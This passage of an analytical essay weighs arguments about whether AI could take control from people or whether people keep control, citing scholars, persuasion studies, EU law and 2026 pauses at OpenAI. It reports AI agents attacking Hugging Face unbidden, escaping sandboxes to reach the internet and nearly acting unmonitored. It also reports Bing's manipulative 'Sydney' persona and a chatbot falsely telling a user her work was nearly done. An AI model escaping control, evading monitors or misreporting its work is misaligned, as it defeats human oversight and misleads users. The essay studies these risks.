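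Harari expects finance to go furthest. A horse can see its owner exchange it for gold coins, but it can't understand money. He told his audience that people might be in the horse's position in ten years, because AI systems would have invented financial devices too complicated for any human brain. In an interview with *The Economist* that August, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he again said ten years, this time comparing people to cows and chickens. In a conversation with Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, published in November, he said it might take five, ten or twenty years. He didn't explain how he reached any of these figures.

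In the same August interview he called money a way of building trust between strangers. He called cryptocurrencies "AI money" because many people trust bitcoin's algorithm more than they trust bankers. But bitcoin runs on fixed rules that people wrote, so its popularity shows that people will trust such rules without a banker, not that they will trust a machine's judgement.

### Who would enforce the words?

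In Davos, Harari used the story of Vortigern to show that hired helpers can have plans of their own. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the Britons were weak and took the country for themselves. But they were armed, and an AI that can only communicate is in a weaker position.

A court order to leave a house cannot force anyone out unless bailiffs are willing to carry it out. Laws similarly depend on judges and police officers to enforce them, and money depends on shopkeepers to accept it. If these people stopped cooperating, an AI that had written every law in the country would control only the text of those laws.

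Harari's reply, made in Davos, is that soldiers act, but someone has to use words to persuade thousands of strangers to become an army. A prime minister can't personally arrest anyone either. She has power because other people do what she says, so an AI wouldn't need a body if enough people did what it said. It might not even have to give orders if it supplied the evidence on which judges decide, as the prosecutor does in the economists' model.

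This is a good answer to the claim that an AI without a body is harmless, but it does not show that people would keep obeying. Soldiers obey a prime minister because they think she has the right to command them, and some of the Soviet units sent into Moscow in 1991 stopped when they doubted that those giving the orders had that right. A human ruler who used AI to seize power could at least claim an office, but an AI would have to hide behind someone who held one, be recognised as an authority itself, or pay people who didn't care whom they worked for.

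Payment is the easiest of these to imagine, since freelancers take work from strangers every day. Payments leave records, though, and a bank can freeze the account. Current AI systems can get a few people to run errands or change their minds, but nobody has shown that one could keep thousands of people working for it once they knew it was an AI and had reason to stop.

### Would AI systems act together?

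Many companies make AI systems, and these systems may obstruct one another. Bales points out that if no system is far ahead of the rest, people could ally with some against others. Even weaker systems under human control would help. An AI that tried to seize power by force would then take a large risk, and might do better to trade.

Rival systems can still harm people without forming an alliance. The pricing programs in Calvano's simulation competed and could not communicate, yet both ended up charging customers too much. Bales mentions a similar possibility, in which many systems with modest goals each take a little and together leave people without enough, like a plague of locusts. He sets it aside because it would need its own paper.

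AI systems may also coordinate. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's agents worked together although nobody had told them to. They all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition offers no protection, because it pushes institutions to replace people with AI. A bank that has a person read every loan application will lose customers to one that uses AI to answer in seconds. The first bank's manager may dislike this as much as her staff do, but if she refuses to change, they will lose their jobs anyway as customers leave.

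*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why nobody may notice how many decisions have been handed to AI in total. No central body sets humanity's goals, and humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways at different times. Each office that hands a few decisions to AI may have a good reason. But if thousands of offices do so, people may lose their ability to set goals together without anyone deciding to give it up. Relying on the same few AI systems could also make those offices fail at the same time.

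### Stopping what nobody understands

The comparison with cows is incomplete because people, unlike cows, built the financial system and can close it. People can control things they don't understand, as the trading pause that ended the Flash Crash showed. A parliament could likewise ban banks from selling any product their own staff can't explain.

But people have to know when to stop a system, and they have to be able to manage without it. In the Flash Crash, anyone could see that something was wrong. If an AI-run financial system moved a little more money each year from housing to data centres, no single day would look like a crisis. By the time people objected, they might depend on that system for their wages and pensions.

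Sahoo thinks the problem is worst in culture, where the loss is hard to notice. Unemployed people know they have no job, but people judge culture by values they learned from it. If AI changed those values, people might be pleased with the result. Complaints, boycotts and elections would then be of little use, because nobody would want to object.

This makes the claim as hard to test as Steven Lukes's idea of power over people's wants, because public contentment would not be evidence for or against it. Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much popular culture is created mainly by people, how much of the selection people do, how much they talk to each other rather than to AI, and how varied the results are. The index would measure the size of AI's role in culture, but not whether people were worse off.

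*Memetic Capture* also says that recommendation systems have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies. It cites only one source for this, from 2014, and the large experiments on feeds since then have mostly found small effects or none. Its other example is "Sydney", a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Articles and posts about Sydney could then be used as training data, and researchers later found it easy to get other companies' models to imitate the character. This shows AI behaviour spreading through culture without anyone planning it. But people had spread the story because it alarmed them, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days.

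### Can people take the work back?

Someone who has delegated a task can often take it back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide and have both an alternative and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They also insist that each step needs its own evidence, so showing that an office relies heavily on AI doesn't prove that the office can't stop using it.

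Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments would lose the ability to stop handing decisions to AI. News and feeds reward quick responses to visible crises, so governments spend on emergencies and neglect prevention. They also hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Officials then get less practice at making decisions, which makes delegation look even more sensible. In his main simulation, the damage becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as a right to challenge the AI's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

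In the model's central equation, officials' capacity falls by up to 8 per cent a year because of delegation and by another 9 per cent if they don't use it. An office that delegated everything would therefore lose 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, falling from 100 points to about 16 in ten years.

The equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise. If the office also spent enough on training to add 10 points a year, it would have about 65 points after ten years and would settle at about 59, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. These numbers are invented, as they are in any such model, but they show that the decline towards zero comes from leaving training out. The timing also depends heavily on the assumed rates of loss. With slower rates, Sahoo himself gets 40 to 50 years.

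He checks the model against American government spending, but the check fails. He puts spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and says this was about 86 per cent of the federal total. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be about 5 per cent.

Sahoo's better argument for leaving training out is that institutions under pressure won't pay for it. A company that keeps people in practice for a job its software does has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Regulators can sometimes solve this. They require pilots at every airline to keep practising what to do when the automatic systems fail, so no airline is at a disadvantage for training them. Nobody can impose such a rule on every army. A general whose officers still planned by hand would be slower than an enemy who relied on machines, and would benefit from the officers' skill only if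 the machines failed.

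## What reasons are there to think that people keep control?

Every route to machine control described so far needs people to co-operate by handing over work, believing what a machine tells them, no longer checking it, or failing to switch it off. Those who expect people to keep control think people won't do these things, or won't do enough of them at once.

### A clever system still needs access

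The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people will keep control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it may transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through institutions that people run. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. For example, a program with more expertise in banking than any banker still can't move money until somebody gives it access to an account.

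Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep a capable AI system from getting power than concentrate on giving it good aims. In an interview that *AI normal technology* (2025) quotes, Narayanan says that a system's power depends partly on the environment it works in, and "that environment is something that we control". People who fear a takeover tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they concentrate on its aims.

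*AI as Normal Technology* argues against having a person approve every decision. Like the housing official with her 80 files, such a reviewer tends to approve decisions without properly checking them, or her employer loses business to one that has no reviewer. The paper favours methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, watching for unusual behaviour, and stopping it automatically at a set limit, as the Chicago exchange did in 2010. It predicts that more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI and telling it exactly what to do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this leaves people much of a role, because people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to next.

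A more practical difficulty is that companies have a reason to keep giving their agents more access, since an agent with none is safe but useless. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think that known methods would have prevented the attack, but say that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

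The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that such controls are not enough unless the system also has the right aims. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle this, because an attack that succeeds when controls are not in use gives little evidence of how well they work.

### How much time does slow adoption buy?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will have time to adjust. In a survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

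Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

The survey is now old, and some organisations adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, as Anthropic has in its own research. Criminals can also adopt it without waiting for institutions to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), so they rely on better defences against misuse rather than on slow adoption. They also admit that the US government has done little to build those defences. Their original essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions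 may be greatest.

Slow adoption would protect people mainly against surprise. The drivers who forgot how to read maps did so over many years, and Kulveit and colleagues already expect people to lose influence gradually. People would have more time to object to a slow loss, but also to get used to it.

Narayanan would reply that nothing forces AI to replace people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that developers could put more effort into systems that help people work together. They think too much research aims at full automation, partly because of economic incentives. The role of incentives supports their claim that people have a choice, but it also suggests that companies will keep pursuing full automation unless somebody changes those incentives.

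### Is there anything there to take control?

Language models may be the wrong kind of thing to seize power. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. The chatbot seems like a character because people find characters easier to think about, just as they talk about what "the market" wants.

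Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day form its own goals and revise its picture of the world as people do. In March 2025 they thought that all existing systems were very far from this, and that making language models bigger would not achieve it. Since then, companies have connected language models to tools and trained them to pursue long tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may not have wanted anything as a person does, but unlike a library catalogue, they worked towards a result over several days and got round obstacles.

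The comparison is also only partly reassuring. Nobody thinks the housing market has a mind, but it can ruin people, and no government can simply switch it off. Farrell and colleagues themselves give the example of central banks before 2008, which summed up the economy in a few figures, paid little attention to housing and missed the instability building up there. DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* quotes an article in which Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, fictional servants that rebelled against their makers, and say we have lived among such things for centuries.

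If AI is another social technology, the likely danger is that people come to depend on it and can't easily change it, more than that it plots against them. It is somewhat reassuring that people learned to limit older social technologies, through measures such as libel laws for newspapers and deposit insurance for banks, but Farrell and colleagues stress that this took long and deliberate political effort. They also worry that the few companies that own large models will keep most of the benefits, a concern closer to Wiener's than to Bostrom's.

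### Are people too hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. Communication could therefore evolve only if people checked what others told them. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and on their side. Mercier thinks these checks more often make people too stubborn than too trusting.

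He points out that most propaganda and campaigning achieves very little. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Even people who accept a strange belief seldom act on it. Of the many Americans who said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring, one went there with a rifle, while others left the restaurant a one-star review.

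The AI experiments count against part of this. In the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, people hardly noticed when a larger share of what they heard was false. A chatbot can pass most of Mercier's checks, since it sounds competent, can answer every doubt with an argument and seems to have nothing to gain. People can also apply these checks only to what they are told, so being suspicious would not tell the housing official about a doctor's letter that the software left out.

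Mercier could answer that paid volunteers have little reason to be careful about an opinion that has no consequences for them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point, and predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Claude has since raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, but participants were giving from a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, although researchers could not ethically run the test that would prove their prediction wrong.

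The view that people keep control has more support outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the AI manipulation of elections many people had predicted did not happen. They also concede that almost nobody predicted some of the harm that did occur, such as chatbots flattering users into delusions.

### Could any centre know enough?

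Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for thinking that no central power can run everything. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but such facts would be useless by the time a ministry had collected them.

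Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

Constant data collection has weakened part of this argument. Ships now broadcast their positions, and a computer can search thousands of cargo bookings for empty space in seconds. Much of the other local knowledge of the kind Hayek described, such as who is near a restaurant and free to deliver a curry, is now in a company's database. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog reasonably argues that complete central planning may be impossible, but that states with sensors and language models could still plan far more than they do now.

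Other knowledge is harder to collect. A baker's till records that she sold her last loaf at eleven, but not that four people looked at the empty shelf and left, or that one of them would have bought rolls if she had suggested it. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is in its employees' habits and is never written down, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption. People also change what they do when someone is watching. The couriers near Chicago who hung their phones in trees gave Amazon the location of their phones rather than their own.

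But Hayek's argument is about whether a central authority could plan well. It doesn't show that an authority with too little knowledge would lose power. Soviet planners didn't know what people wanted, and citizens queued for shoes that didn't fit, but the planners ran the economy for decades. An AI also wouldn't have to replace the market. If it had money, it could buy tin at the market price and so benefit from everyone's local knowledge.

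### Feeling more capable

People may hand work to AI only as long as it helps them do what they want, which would be a good reason to expect them to keep control. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The participants kept video diaries in 2025, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices.

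Most said that using AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, and how much they used it seemed to depend on this feeling. One man fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part whose name he didn't know. A woman in Singapore credited AI with improving how she spoke at work, and with the respect and higher pay that followed.

Some people kept using chatbots after the chatbots made errors. One repeatedly assured a business owner that her presentation for investors was nearly ready, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had made up an important figure about an investment said he hadn't lost trust in it because he had never trusted it.

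This weakens the idea that people will drop a system that serves them badly. They kept using it even when it was wrong and, in several cases, even though they feared it was making them less capable. Some of the people who gained the most had unstable lives and little support. They also used chatbots for the most personal matters, so bad advice could harm them the most.

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory. The mended door is real regardless of how its owner feels about it. The higher pay is real too, but the chatbot may not have caused it, and she may not keep the skill without the chatbot. The participants gained least in dealing with institutions, and they generally did not feel that AI gave them more say over government, the job market or AI itself. A German actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." Someone can therefore gain considerable control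 over her daily life while losing her share of influence over everything else, as accounts of gradual disempowerment predict.

The study can't show how common this is. It recruited only daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt no benefit and given up. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research, and several of the researchers worked there. A more direct way to test real agency would be to take the chatbot away for a month and check which of the new abilities were left.

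### The right to refuse

European law gives people several ways to refuse what a machine offers or decides, besides the protections for app workers.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A feed that made its users a couple of degrees colder towards their political opponents would probably be legal. No regulator appears to have fined anyone under the ban in its first year.

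People have made more use of the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each ranking system that works without profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch campaign group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made this option hard to find and returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to choose and to respect users' choice. Meta said it would appeal.

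Some people will choose a chronological feed if it is easy to use, as some X users have. Meta has a reason to hide its own chronological feed, since people spent less time on its platforms when an algorithm didn't rank their posts.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, unless a law permits it, a contract requires it, or they have explicitly agreed. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if banks rely heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority.

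In February 2025, the same court ruled for an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used personal data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

These cases show that the rights work, but slowly. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for suspensions that had begun in 2018. Each right also depends on someone noticing the problem, and most people won't go to court over a phone contract. Governments can also take the rights away. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. All these laws apply to companies, so they support human control only while companies can control their systems.

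### When OpenAI stopped

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models at least twice. On 20 July, it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

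OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can still stop its systems, since no model prevented them and OpenAI survived 11 days without its best models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, as one would expect from their theory.

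However, OpenAI acted only after its agents had got out, and it can only stop activity that it detects. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw that affected its safeguards in live use, but the two groups have not verified this.

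OpenAI had also spent its summer pause strengthening the barriers that a model got past in September. During the second pause, it set teams of agents to look for more holes. The agents broke out of their restricted environments and reached the internet, though OpenAI says none found an easy way to do so while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the holes they found. Security testing should work this way, but it also means OpenAI now relies partly on agents to test whether agents can escape.

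Nobody outside the company made it stop or could have made it wait longer. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard, but it also judges what is adequate. Companies can also change such promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its commitment to pause is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is when any company would be most tempted to carry on.

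Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how the companies manage those agents. A company that paused to fix its safeguards would then lose less ground to competitors that faced the same penalties.
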